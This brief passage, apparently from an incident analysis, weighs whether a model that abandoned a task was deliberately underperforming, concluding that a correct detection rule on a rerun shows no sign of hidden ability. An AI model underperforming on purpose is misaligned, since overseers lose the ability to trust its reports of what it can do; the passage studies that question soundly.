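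The incident provides even less evidence about underperformance. The model abandoned its task, but when Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct detection rule, so there is no sign that it was hiding the ability to write one.
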